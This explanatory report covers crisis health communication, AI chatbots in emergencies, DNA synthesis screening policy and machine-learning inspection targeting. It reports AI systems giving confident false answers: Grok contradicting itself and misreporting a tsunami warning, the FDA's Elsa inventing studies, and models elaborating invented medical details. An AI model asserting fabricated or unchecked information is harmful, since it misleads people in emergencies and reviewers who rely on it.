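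WHO made a similar mistake about how the virus spread. On 28 March 2020, it posted "FACT: COVID-19 is NOT airborne", with advice about droplets and washing hands. In July, 239 scientists supported an open letter urging health bodies to take airborne spread seriously. WHO moved slowly towards their view over the next year and a half. Meanwhile, many schools and offices disinfected surfaces with money they might have spent on ventilation.

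A health agency should change its advice as evidence improves, but these reversals damaged trust because the original statements had been so certain. Someone who is told "we don't know yet, but wash your hands for now" has little reason to feel misled when the advice changes, whereas after a flat denial they may conclude that the agency was lying or that it will be wrong again about vaccines. Social media made this worse by keeping the old posts available to anyone who wanted to embarrass the agency.

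Platforms sometimes enforced official certainty about questions that were still open. In February 2021, Facebook began removing claims that the virus was man-made. It stopped in May, when President Joe Biden ordered a review of the virus's origins and the possibility of a laboratory accident entered mainstream debate. Whatever the virus's origin, the policy gave people who distrusted official accounts a real example of suppressed debate.

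WHO's *Working together to tackle the infodemic* (2020) argues that people who trust health authorities are more likely to follow their advice, and that delayed, unclear or inconsistent communication can damage this trust. In experiments by Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues with more than 13,000 Americans and Danes, describing a vaccine's drawbacks frankly made people less willing to take it but increased their trust in health authorities. Vague reassurance reduced trust without making people more willing to be vaccinated. Candour may therefore mean that fewer people get vaccinated during a campaign, but it may help agencies in the next crisis, when other people may be in charge.

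The overall damage to trust is uncertain. According to the Pew Research Center, the share of Americans with at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists to act in the public interest fell from 87% in April 2020 to 73% in October 2023, then rose slightly. The fall was much steeper among Republicans than among Democrats. Reversals may explain part of the fall, but lockdowns, school closures and politicians who attacked scientists for their own reasons may also have contributed.

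### Chatbots and fake pictures in emergencies

The Facebook study's basic calculation, persuasion multiplied by exposure, also applies to AI. People can ignore a campaign's chatbot, but in an emergency many will start a conversation with a chatbot themselves, because they have urgent questions and official phone lines are busy. A chatbot could then reach as many people as a popular newspaper while being as persuasive as a personal conversation.

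An AI chatbot's answers may be least reliable when people need them most. During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab examined about 130,000 posts on X that involved Grok. Grok sometimes confirmed and sometimes denied the damage shown in an AI-generated video of a destroyed airport, in replies posted within a minute of each other. It told some users the following month, as a tsunami crossed the Pacific, that Hawaii's warning had been cancelled when it was still in force. Later models are better at searching for current information, but searching doesn't help much when the first reports are wrong.

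A correct chatbot may not be enough either. In a randomised study published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and where they should seek help. The language models on their own named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 35%, no better than people using other sources of their choice. The people using the models often left out important details or failed to pick the right suggestion from the answer. The models dated from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. But people who are ill and frightened are also likely to describe their symptoms less well than the study's volunteers did.

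In 2025, Mahmud Omar and colleagues gave six language models 300 short medical cases, each with one invented detail, such as a disease or laboratory test that did not exist. Depending on the model, 50% to 82% of the answers accepted the invented detail or elaborated on it. Instructing the models to use only verified information reduced the average rate from 66% to 44%. This matters early in an outbreak, when many people will ask about symptoms and cures that began as rumours.

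AI-generated images now appear routinely during disasters. When Hurricane Melissa hit Jamaica in October 2025, AFP found dozens of fake videos, many with the watermark of OpenAI's video generator, Sora. Jamaica's information minister asked people to rely on official channels. The COVID-19 evidence suggests some caution about inferring harm, such as failures to evacuate, from the number of fakes. Even a large number can be a small part of what people see, and many viewers may treat them as entertainment.

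But a fake can do harm without persuading the public. In December 2025, after a small earthquake in north-west England, a picture that appeared to show serious damage to a railway bridge in Lancaster spread online. Journalists suspected it was AI-generated. Network Rail, which runs the tracks, stopped trains for about an hour and a half while staff inspected the bridge, delaying 32 services. They found no damage. Managers were right to check, but in a large disaster rescuers might receive hundreds of such pictures, and each inspection would take a crew away from somewhere else.

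Official overconfidence is also likely to remain a problem with AI chatbots. In March 2020, a chatbot that followed WHO would have told everyone that COVID-19 was not airborne. Twitter users could at least watch aerosol scientists argue with WHO and judge the scientists' evidence. A chatbot could also present that disagreement, and could update its answer for every user within minutes when the evidence changed. Whether it does depends largely on how its developer handles questions that health agencies appear to have settled.

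Researchers would also find it harder to measure the damage from misleading chatbot answers. Allen, Watts and Rand could compare flagged and unflagged links because Facebook had released data on how many people saw each one. There is no comparable public record of what chatbots tell people in an emergency, so a misleading answer could reach as many people as the *Tribune* headline without outsiders being able to count them.

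## Rule-making when AI speeds up biology and chemistry

Governments have days to decide what to tell people in a pandemic, but ordinary rules about hazards take years. Officials have to gather evidence, publish a draft, answer comments and often defend the result in court. If the technology keeps changing in the meantime, a rule can be out of date before it takes effect.

Technology tends to change faster than the rules that govern it, which legal scholars call the *pacing problem*. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, gave two causes in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011). Legislators write many laws as if the technology will not change much, and legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower at changing those laws.

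Acting early has its own difficulty, now known as the *Collingridge dilemma* after the British scholar David Collingridge, who described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, it is easy to change, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, factories, jobs and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. For example, banning leaded petrol would have been fairly cheap in 1925, when the evidence of harm was thin, but by 1965 carmakers had been designing engines around the fuel for decades.

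AI could make both problems worse by producing more new things and spreading them sooner, although software that gives earlier warning of dangerous chemicals would help.

### Backlogs and fixed delays

Suppose companies submit 100 novel products a year and an agency can assess 80, so the backlog grows by 20 a year. If AI triples both rates, companies submit 300 products, the agency assesses 240, and the backlog grows by 60 a year, even though the agency still assesses 80% of what it receives. To hold the growth at 20, the agency would have to assess 280 products a year, three and a half times as many as before.

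After five years, the backlog would be 300 products instead of 100. A new applicant would wait 15 months in either case, because the faster agency also reviews three times as many products each month. The harm to the public therefore depends on whether companies can sell their products while they wait. If they can, three times as many unassessed products would be in use.

Making a rule involves delays that software cannot remove. Suppose a rule takes five years, and three of those years go to things nobody can hurry, such as animal tests, public comments and the time factories need to change their equipment. If AI makes the other two years of work ten times faster, the rule still takes 3.2 years. Even if AI did that work instantly, the rule would take three years. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law.

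If AI also cut the time between generations of a product from five years to one, a rule that used to arrive one generation late would now arrive about three generations late, even though the agency was working faster than before.

### What has sped up

IFP's *How to secure the DNA supply chain* describes how researchers used Evo 2, a model trained on DNA instead of ordinary text, to design working bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. Some were different enough from known viruses to count as new species. The researchers, at the Arc Institute and Stanford University, released a preprint in September 2025 and published the work in *Science* in August 2026. They made and tested about 300 designs, and only 16 (about 5%) worked, so the model's designs were of little use without a laboratory to test them.

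Robots can do some of that testing. In February 2026, OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a company with automated laboratories in Boston, reported that GPT-5 had designed experiments for Ginkgo's machines. The aim was to lower the cost of making proteins without living cells. Over six rounds, the machines tried more than 36,000 mixtures, and the best cost 40% less than the previous record. People still prepared the ingredients and loaded the machines. The companies were describing their own system and had optimised it for a single protein.

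In materials science, the gap between designing and making things is much wider. In 2023, Google DeepMind's GNoME predicted about 380,000 stable crystals that were new to its databases. That year, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, reported making 41 materials in 17 days. At that pace, it would need more than 400 years to make everything on GNoME's list. Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and other chemists re-examined the laboratory's data and concluded that it had not made any new materials.

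Medicines found with AI still have to pass tests that take longer than the search. Insilico Medicine, which uses AI to find drugs, says it took about 18 months to choose a molecule to treat a disease that scars the lungs. It published results from a 71-patient trial in 2025, more than four years after making that choice, and the drug then needed larger trials.

The number of applications is therefore a better guide to regulators' future workload than the number of AI designs. Most designs will never be made, and an agency usually gets involved only when somebody wants to make or sell something. Some regulators were struggling with applications long before AI could have added many.

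### Waiting for the EPA

A company that wants to make a new chemical in the United States has to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The law gives the agency 90 days to review the chemical, which it can extend by up to another 90. Since 2016, companies have had to wait for a decision before starting production. In 2023, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the EPA had finished fewer than one in ten of these reviews within 90 days. In May 2025, the EPA said that more than 500 new chemicals were past their legal deadline and that it had a backlog of over 12,000 pesticide reviews. It planned to assign more than 130 additional staff to the backlogs.

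The backlog can harm the public as well as the companies, which cannot sell these chemicals while they wait. Some of the new chemicals are meant to replace more harmful ones, which stay in use during the delay.

About 42,000 chemicals are in active use in the United States, and companies can keep selling a chemical already in use while the EPA reviews it. In December 2016, the EPA chose methylene chloride, a solvent in paint strippers that had killed dozens of people, as one of the first ten chemicals to evaluate under its new powers. It published its evaluation in June 2020 and banned most uses in May 2024, almost seven and a half years after it began.

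AI could help regulators read studies faster. The US Food and Drug Administration gave its staff a language model called Elsa in June 2025, partly to speed up reviews. Some employees told CNN the next month that Elsa had invented studies. Reviewers may approve something dangerous if they don't check its citations, but checking every one may take up most of the time it saves.

### DNA screening as a voluntary practice

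A scientist can order synthetic DNA by sending a supplier the sequence as a text file, and receive the physical molecule by post. Many suppliers first check whether the sequence is associated with a dangerous pathogen or toxin, and whether the customer has a legitimate reason to order it. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) describes this step as the main opportunity to prevent misuse, because it is where a digital design becomes physical material.

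*The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the idea of nucleic acid screening to the period after 2002, when scientists in New York State announced that they had made poliovirus from synthetic DNA. In December 2006, a federal advisory board recommended common screening standards and said that federally funded researchers should buy only from suppliers that met them. Officials preferred voluntary guidelines, which would be easier to update than a law and would not need a new regulatory body.

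In 2009, two of the largest gene synthesis suppliers proposed a fully automated check that would be quicker and cheaper than having experts examine suspicious orders. Critics said it would catch fewer dangerous orders, and the companies dropped it within a few months. That November, five suppliers, including those two, founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose screening protocol required expert review. The US government published its own voluntary guidance in 2010.

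According to Epstein and colleagues, a 2015 report found that DNA suppliers widely complied with the voluntary screening system. But the price of DNA kept falling while the experts who did the screening cost the same, so screening took up a growing share of suppliers' costs. Gammack, who heads a DNA company, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that suppliers who skip screening may win the order. He wants the government to make screening compulsory for everyone.

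Updating the guidance was also harder than officials had hoped. A review that began in 2018 soon lapsed. The government restarted it in August 2020, published a draft in April 2022 and finished in October 2023. The new guidance covered more kinds of genetic material but was still voluntary.

### The October deadline

The first US screening requirement came out of concern about AI. In October 2023, President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI that told funding agencies to make screening a condition of their grants. The White House published the details in a framework in 2024. According to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*, the first stage was due to take effect on 26 April 2025 and a second, stricter stage on 13 October 2026.

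Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. On 5 May, nine days after the first stage was due to begin, he signed another order giving officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework. They missed that deadline by 15 months. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also had not produced the technical specifications that Biden's order called for.

By October 2026, it was hard to tell which requirements applied. Eleven days before the second stage was due, Ram (2026), writing for the legal news service Law360, treated the deadline as still in force and noted that the guidance suppliers needed had not appeared. Epstein and colleagues had already described the framework as rescinded. The government's page, ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, said that agencies would revise or replace the framework and that an update would follow once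 they had done so.

The White House finally issued a new policy on 5 November 2026. As NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains, scientists with federal money for life-science research may buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, only from certified suppliers. These suppliers must use NIST-verified software to screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides, the units of DNA. They must also check their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. Scientists who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years, and one person's violation can count against a whole university.

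The long wait produced a better rule in some ways. The 2024 framework let suppliers declare that they complied, whereas NIST will now test them. Independent testing seems worthwhile, because a 2025 study found a weakness in some screening software, which suppliers then patched. But the new policy will not take full effect until October 2027, a year after the stricter stage of the old framework was due.

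Its success also depends on money that Congress has not guaranteed. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*, says the Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy considers the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress but is unsure that NIST will have the funds to do so much so quickly. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also welcomes the policy but expects it to create a lot of work for biosafety officers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that the policy covers only newly made benchtop machines and merely encourages manufacturers to take back old ones. She would also like more spending on vaccines and hospitals, which would help with natural outbreaks too.

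### Buyers without federal money

The policy does not bind companies, private laboratories or individuals who receive no federal research money. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that this group does about a quarter of American research on human pathogens. A supplier that sells to customers with and without federal funding may decide to screen everyone, but NTI notes that it doesn't have to. A supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening.

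Congress could close this gap. In January 2026, Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would require suppliers to screen orders and customers, no matter who is paying. The House of Representatives has a similar bill, and legislators in California and New York have introduced their own. In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined DNA manufacturers in calling for a national law, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Both federal bills will expire in January 2027 if Congress has not passed them, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

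The table compares the new US policy with rules elsewhere, as Mehta and Hopkins described them in October 2026.

| Place | Who would have to screen | Penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Suppliers to federally funded life scientists | Loss of funding, up to five years' ineligibility | Issued November 2026, full force October 2027 |
| United Kingdom | Nobody, since the guidance is voluntary | None | Published October 2024 |
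| European Union | All businesses that make or sell synthetic DNA there | Up to 5% of worldwide annual revenue | Proposed December 2025, adoption expected in 2027 |
| New Zealand | Private and public suppliers | Regulators would work out the procedures | Stalled by a dispute over genetically modified organisms |

The EU proposal would apply regardless of who funds the buyer, so it would avoid the gap in the American rules. Most other countries have no rules at all. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) report in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* that only a small fraction of the world's more than 700 known suppliers have screening that outsiders can identify. The size of the US market may help, because American customers buy 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA. Mehta and Hopkins think a US law covering all foreign suppliers who sell there could reach about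 half of global orders.

The federal advisory board made its recommendation about funding in December 2006, and scientists will not have to follow it in full until October 2027, almost 21 years later. Officials preferred voluntary guidance, reviews lapsed, and a new president discarded his predecessor's work. AI had nothing to do with the delay for most of that time, and faster drafting would have made little difference.

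Worry about AI may even have sped up federal action on screening. Mehta and Hopkins count three such actions between 2006 and 2018, and 18 from 2022 to early 2026. Their count includes letters and failed bills, so it partly measures how much politicians talked about the subject. But the first funding requirement came from an order on AI.

Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), who work at the non-profit Sentinel Bio, welcomed the new policy the day after its release in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*. They also warned that technical advances were already straining screening. They remain optimistic about improving it but say they would turn to other safeguards if it became much less reliable.

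### Software that drafts rules

Some governments hope to save time by using AI to draft rules. In April 2025, the United Arab Emirates announced a plan to use AI to draft and amend laws, which it expected to make lawmaking 70% faster. In January 2026, ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini and have them ready for White House review within 30 days. The department's top lawyer told staff that the rules needed only to be "good enough". Its responsibilities include the safety of aircraft, gas pipelines and trains that carry toxic chemicals.

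The gain from using AI only to draft rules is likely to be modest. If officials spend six months of a five-year process writing, a program that writes instantly saves six months. Officials also learn by writing. Someone who tries to define "paint stripper" may discover that the rule would ban a product hospitals need, but might miss the problem when checking a fluent draft.

AI can also help governments remove rules. Officials in Ohio used software to search the state's regulations and say they cut 2.2 million words of unnecessary text, which could free staff for more useful work. In July 2025, the *Washington Post* described a much more ambitious plan by the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, to use an AI tool to help eliminate about 100,000 of some 200,000 federal rules. The housing department had already used the tool on more than 1,000 sections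 of its regulations in under two weeks. An employee there said it had made several errors, including wrongly flagging some regulations as misreading the law.

American agencies usually have to ask for comments before repealing a rule, as they do before making one, and they need good reasons. In 1983, the Supreme Court ruled against the government for dropping a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts without properly explaining why. A language model can write a plausible explanation for almost any repeal, even one officials chose for other reasons, so a judge may find it harder to tell whether anyone weighed the evidence.

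These procedures account for much of the time that AI cannot save, so it is tempting to skip them. In April 2025, Trump told agencies to repeal rules they considered unlawful, and to do so without asking for comments where a legal exception allowed it. Skipping comments saves time, but if the software has got a safety rule wrong, the people who know the factory or the chemical may not get a chance to point it out.

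### Rules designed to change

Another response to the pacing problem is to write rules that officials can update without starting over, as the negotiators of the Montreal Protocol did. The new DNA policy similarly has NIST maintain the list of dangerous sequences and calls for a review at least every four years. NTI wants Congress to require new rules within a year of passing a law and a review every two years after that. According to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, the Senate bill would also set up a "sandbox" at NIST, where people could test biosecurity tools and officials could develop more flexible policies.

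Regulators can also define a hazard by its effects instead of listing it by name. A US policy from July 2026 does this for research that could make pathogens more dangerous. According to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*, the policy replaces a system based mainly on lists with a broader risk assessment that can apply to any biological agent. Such a rule should last longer because it can cover organisms that were unknown when officials wrote it.

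A rule based on an experiment's possible consequences is harder to follow than a list of viruses. A laboratory can check a list in a minute, but somebody has to judge whether an experiment might have serious consequences. Institutions with federal life-science funding now have to make that judgment for all their proposed and current life-science research, which creates another queue. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* quotes Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for tighter controls, as saying that the policy could turn out anywhere from too permissive to too restrictive. Gronvall thinks its purpose is to discourage infectious disease research in general.

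Chemical regulators can avoid a backlog by covering a whole family of substances at once. In January 2023, five European countries proposed restricting more than 10,000 PFAS, long-lasting chemicals used in products such as non-stick pans and waterproof clothing. AI makes it easier to alter a molecule slightly, but a company could not escape such a rule by doing so. However, a proposal that affects so many industries takes a long time to settle. This one drew more than 5,600 comments, and the European Chemicals Agency did not plan to finish its scientific assessment until the end of 2026.

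Frequent changes may also discourage suppliers from buying expensive screening equipment, since the standard could change in two years. A large firm can absorb that risk more easily than a small one, and Mehta and Hopkins warn that screening rules could protect the biggest suppliers from competition. Each review also gives lobbyists another chance to weaken the rule.

Finally, a schedule for updating rules works only if officials keep to it. Trump's order in May 2025 allowed 90 days to revise the DNA framework, but the revision took 18 months. Researchers spent that time unsure which rules applied, because the government had withdrawn the old version before the new one was ready. It could have avoided most of the confusion by keeping the old version in force until then.

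## Machine learning in inspection and supervision

A company has little reason to obey a new rule if it never expects an inspection. Agencies can usually visit only a small share of the places they regulate. Under the US Clean Water Act, for example, federal and state officials oversee more than 300,000 facilities and inspect fewer than 10% of them in a year, according to Stanford News' *Stanford students deploy machine learning to aid environmental monitoring* (2018). Machine learning can help agencies choose which sites to inspect. Financial regulators call software for monitoring and inspecting companies *supervisory technology*, or suptech.

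### How a model chooses sites

The basic method has four steps.

1. The agency gathers records of past inspections. Each record describes a site, including its industry, location and earlier violations, and notes whether the inspector found anything wrong.
2. A program looks for patterns that distinguish the violators. It then estimates how likely each site is to fail an inspection, including sites that nobody has visited.
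3. The agency weighs that probability by the harm a violation could do, so that a leaking solvent tank ranks above a missing form.
4. Inspectors visit the sites with the highest scores, and their findings go back into the training data.

Suppose an agency oversees 10,000 sites, 10% of which break the rules, and can make 500 visits a year. If it picks sites at random, it will find about 50 violators. If it uses a model to pick them and 40% of the visits uncover a violation, it will find 200 and miss the other 800.

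Some firms then learn what raises their score and change what they report, which lowers the model's hit rate to 25%. The agency now finds 125 violators in its 500 visits. If it reserves 100 of those visits for sites picked at random, it will find 100 violators through the model and 10 through the random visits, or 110 in all.

The random visits cause the agency to miss 15 violators, but they provide data from sites chosen without the model. Without them, the agency would learn almost nothing about sites with low scores, and each new version of the model would overlook the same kinds of sites as the last. But 100 visits a year is a small sample. If 10 of them uncover a violation, the true rate could be from about 5% to 18%. After five years of similar results, the range narrows to about 7% to 13%.

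Even that may be too imprecise to show why the hit rate fell. The high-scoring firms may have cleaned up or only learned to look safe. If 75 violators had cleaned up, the violation rate across all sites would have dropped only from 10% to 9.25%.

### Simulations and a field test

The Stanford researchers Miyuki Hino, Elinor Benami and Nina Brooks applied this method to water pollution in 2018. They trained models on past inspections, scored every facility, and compared four ways of using the scores. They predicted that inspectors would find up to seven times as many violations as before under the fewest constraints, and about twice as many under more realistic limits on budgets and inspection frequency. No inspector visited the sites the model chose, so these predictions were not tested in the field.

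Researchers have tested a similar model in the field for hazardous waste. The E&E Lab, a research group at the University of Chicago, built it with the EPA from nearly two decades of records. A simulation predicted a 46% rise in the share of inspections that found a severe violation. *Can Machine Learning Improve the Environment?* notes that the data covered only about 2% of sites, which officials had not chosen at random, so the model might have failed on the rest. EPA staff remained unconvinced by the simulation, so the researchers proposed a contest. As Bay Area Science describes it, the agency and the model each chose half of the facilities over several years. The model's hit rate was 79% higher than the agency's. The E&E Lab puts the advantage at 82% and says that the EPA then decided to use the model nationwide.

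The researchers were reporting on their own model, but a field test against experienced officials is much stronger evidence than a simulation. The model also cannot make up for inspections that never happen. Borst (2026) reports in *Watchdog* that an inspector general found inspections of large hazardous-waste producers were 20% below quota from 2020 to 2024.

The evidence on workplace safety comes from a real experiment and a simulation. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) used to list workplaces with high injury rates. Its local offices often couldn't visit all of them, so software picked some at random. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) used this random selection to measure the effect of inspections. On average, an inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, a drop of 9%.

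Johnson, Levine and Toffel used machine learning to identify which workplaces OSHA should have inspected. OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries as it did by targeting those where a visit would prevent the most. Targeting those with the most predicted injuries would have done nearly as well. Other agencies could adopt this second approach more easily, because they can predict injuries from ordinary records, whereas measuring the effect of a visit usually takes an experiment. *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2024) estimates that better targeting could have led to up to 16,000 fewer injured workers over a decade, but OSHA did not try the new method in the field.

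| Subject | Simulated gain from the model | Gain in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Water pollution | Two to seven times as many violations found | Not tested in the study |
| Hazardous waste | 46% higher hit rate | 79% or 82% higher hit rate |
| Workplace safety | Up to twice as many injuries prevented | Not tested, though ordinary inspections cut serious injuries by 9% |
| Air pollution | Almost twice the detection rate | Trial proposed in 2026 |

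The air-pollution trial would also study the inspectors. According to J-PAL's *The Robot Made Me Do It*, the researchers plan to give EPA inspectors access to a model's predictions in stages, and to use surveys and interviews to learn how that access changes their beliefs and choices. Inspectors who distrust the predictions may ignore them, and then even an accurate model will achieve little.

### What the model looks for

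A model learns to predict the outcome that its training records count as a success, called the *label*, and an agency can choose the wrong label. Data Science for Social Good, a programme that worked on an earlier model for the EPA, found that 30% of hazardous-waste inspections identified a violation, and about 26% of those led to formal enforcement. A model that predicts any violation may send inspectors to sites where the only problem is poor paperwork. If the label is formal enforcement instead, the model has far fewer examples to learn from and will also learn which companies officials were willing to punish in the past.

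The most thorough study of this problem is *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024), which examined about 148 million US tax returns and 780,000 audits, mainly from the 2014 tax year. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) does not record taxpayers' race, so the researchers estimated it from names and neighbourhoods. They found that the IRS had audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others.

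Much of the gap came from people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for workers on low incomes. The IRS selected most audits of these claimants automatically, using a model designed to find wrongly claimed credits. Ordinary audit records could not show what another model would have found, because they cover only the returns the IRS chose to audit. The researchers got around this by using nearly 72,000 IRS audits of randomly selected taxpayers.

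Among people claiming the credit, the actual audit rate was 3.00% for Black taxpayers and 1.04% for others. When the researchers simulated audits using a model designed to detect wrongly claimed credits, the rates were similar, at 2.84% and 1.09%. When the model was designed to find the largest total of unpaid tax instead, the disparity reversed, with rates of 0.45% for Black taxpayers and 1.71% for others. The largest sums came from claimants who hid business income, and these claimants were disproportionately not Black.

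The second model would also have found more unpaid tax, but each audit would have cost more because auditing a business takes longer than sending a taxpayer a letter about their children. The IRS may have had a sensible administrative reason for its choice, and the result could have arisen without anyone intending it. In September 2023, the agency said it would substantially reduce its postal audits of people claiming the credit.

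Benami, Whitaker and colleagues found in *The Distributive Effects of Risk Prediction in Environmental Compliance* that design choices in a risk-prediction model can create or reduce unequal treatment in environmental enforcement. For example, factories in a poor district may have clean records only because inspectors have rarely visited them.

### Use in 2025 and 2026

England's Environment Agency is moving from routine inspections at fixed intervals to visits based on risk, according to Envirotec's *Environment Agency to deploy AI to target waste crime and non compliance* (2026). The agency plans to use machine learning to spot odd figures in companies' waste reports and to identify firms whose bankruptcy might leave pollution behind. Routine inspections are a poor way to find criminals, but they do send inspectors to sites that look safe. If the agency drops them without keeping some random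 visits, it will lose the information they provide about those sites.

Surveys of financial supervisors suggest that many now use AI, though mostly for simple work. Central Banking's *Supervisors report sharp increase in AI adoption* (2026) found that the share of supervisory authorities using AI rose from 24.2% in 2025 to about three-quarters in 2026. Only 35 institutions answered in 2026, and they may not be the same ones that answered in 2025. Central Banking's *Supervision Benchmarks 2026* (2026) reports that the most common uses were summarising and preparing documents, while 45.7% of respondents used AI to analyse data.

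A larger survey of 130 regulators, reported in the *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Garvey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), found more limited use of AI because it asked how far each authority had got. Nearly half were still exploring AI or not using it, and a third were running pilots. About 31% were testing or using it to look for market misconduct, and 27% to supervise companies' defences against money laundering. Some also used it for licensing and to help draft rules.

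*Starting with the basics* (2025), from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, lists outdated technology, worries about data security and a lack of technical skills as obstacles for supervisors. Starling Insights' *Closing the Gap in AI-Powered SupTech* (2026) cites a survey in which 85% of financial authorities in advanced economies used supervisory technology, compared with 53% in emerging and developing ones. Buying one more tool may not help much. *Making suptech work*, a study of 112 authorities in 97 countries, found that those with a combined plan for digital systems, data and supervisory technology put substantially more applications into use, while a plan for only one of these was not enough.

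### Elsa at the Food and Drug Administration

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) introduced its AI assistant, Elsa, much faster than the EPA introduced its targeting model. In May 2025, the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, gave the agency until the end of June to make generative AI available in all its centres. The agency launched Elsa on 2 June. The FDA said that staff were already using it to review clinical trial plans and to identify high-priority targets for inspection. It could also summarise reports of side effects and compare the labels on medicines.

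In July 2025, FDA employees told CNN that Elsa, the agency's language model, invented studies and could not answer some basic questions about the agency's own files. Jeremy Walsh, the FDA's head of AI, acknowledged that Elsa could make things up, as other language models do. Commissioner Marty Makary pointed out that staff did not have to use it. By December 2025, the FDA said that more than 70% of staff had chosen to use Elsa, and it was giving them more AI tools that could carry out multi-step tasks, including some for inspections.

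Those figures suggest that Elsa is useful, but people may like a tool that saves time even if it sometimes misleads them. The FDA could test whether Elsa misleads reviewers by giving them files with known flaws and comparing how many they find with and without it. Such a test matters more for Elsa than for a model that ranks factories, because an inspector who spends a day at a clean site learns that the ranking was wrong, while an invented study can go unnoticed in a drug review for years.

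### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a model to score applications for childcare benefit by their risk of error or fraud. Officials then checked the applications with the highest scores by hand. The score depended partly on whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. According to an Amnesty International investigation in 2021, the officials received no explanation of why an application had scored highly, so they had little basis for disputing the score.

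The authority could stop payments while it investigated, and it often demanded a whole year's benefit back over a small mistake, such as a missing signature or an unpaid part of a parent's own contribution. Families owed tens of thousands of euros, and many lost their savings or their homes. The government has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

The model was only one cause of the harm. Fraud investigators also pursued all the clients of certain childcare agencies without an algorithm, and the highest administrative court upheld the demands for full repayment until October 2019. A better model would have subjected fewer innocent families to this system, but the system would still have been unfair to those who had made a small mistake.

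In December 2020, a parliamentary committee concluded that officials, ministers, legislators and judges had all failed these families. Mark Rutte's government resigned the next month. The data protection authority later fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data.

Rutte's party nevertheless won the most seats in the election that March, so the scandal's effect on the government's legitimacy is hard to judge from the vote. It is easier to see in the agency's work. The agency stopped using the model and needed years and a large new staff to compensate the victims. Agencies that deal with physical hazards also depend on people's trust. Inspectors often learn about a leak or a blocked fire exit because a worker calls them, and a worker who thinks officials accuse people unfairly may not call.

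### Disasters with no training data

Inspection models work best on violations that happen often. If each of 10,000 chemical plants had a 1-in-100,000 chance of a catastrophic explosion in any year, twenty years of records would contain about two explosions. A model can't learn much from two examples, and it may pick up details unrelated to the cause.

Data on common accidents can be a misleading substitute for data on rare disasters. In March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. An independent panel led by former US secretary of state James Baker found that BP had taken its low rate of personal injuries as a sign that its processes were safe. Injury counts mostly reflect falls, cuts and strains, and are little help in judging whether a pressure valve works. A model that ranked workplaces by predicted injuries could have led inspectors to the same mistake.

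Weighing risk by harm helps only if someone can estimate the risk. A plant with a 1-in-10,000 chance of killing 500 people this year has an expected toll of 0.05 deaths, compared with 0.01 for a workshop with a 1-in-100 chance of killing one person, so the plant should be inspected first. But past accidents cannot show whether the plant's true chance is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000, and at the lower figure the workshop should be inspected first.

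Engineers look for early signs of a major accident, such as failed alarms, overdue maintenance and small gas releases. These are common enough for a model to use, if companies record them honestly. An agency can also set a fixed inspection schedule for any site where an accident could be catastrophic, whatever risk score the model gives it. In April 2013, a fertiliser depot in West, Texas, that OSHA had last inspected in 1985 exploded and killed 15 people.

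### When the firm has better software

Regulated firms can use AI too, and in finance they are ahead of their regulators. In the survey by Garvey and colleagues, 40% of firms described their use of AI as advanced, compared with 20% of regulators. S&P Global cites a separate survey in which 30% of financial institutions had deployed generative AI broadly, compared with 2% of their supervisors. Many regulators also don't know how firms use AI. Global News reports that only 24% of authorities collect data on this, and that 43% have no plans to start within two years.

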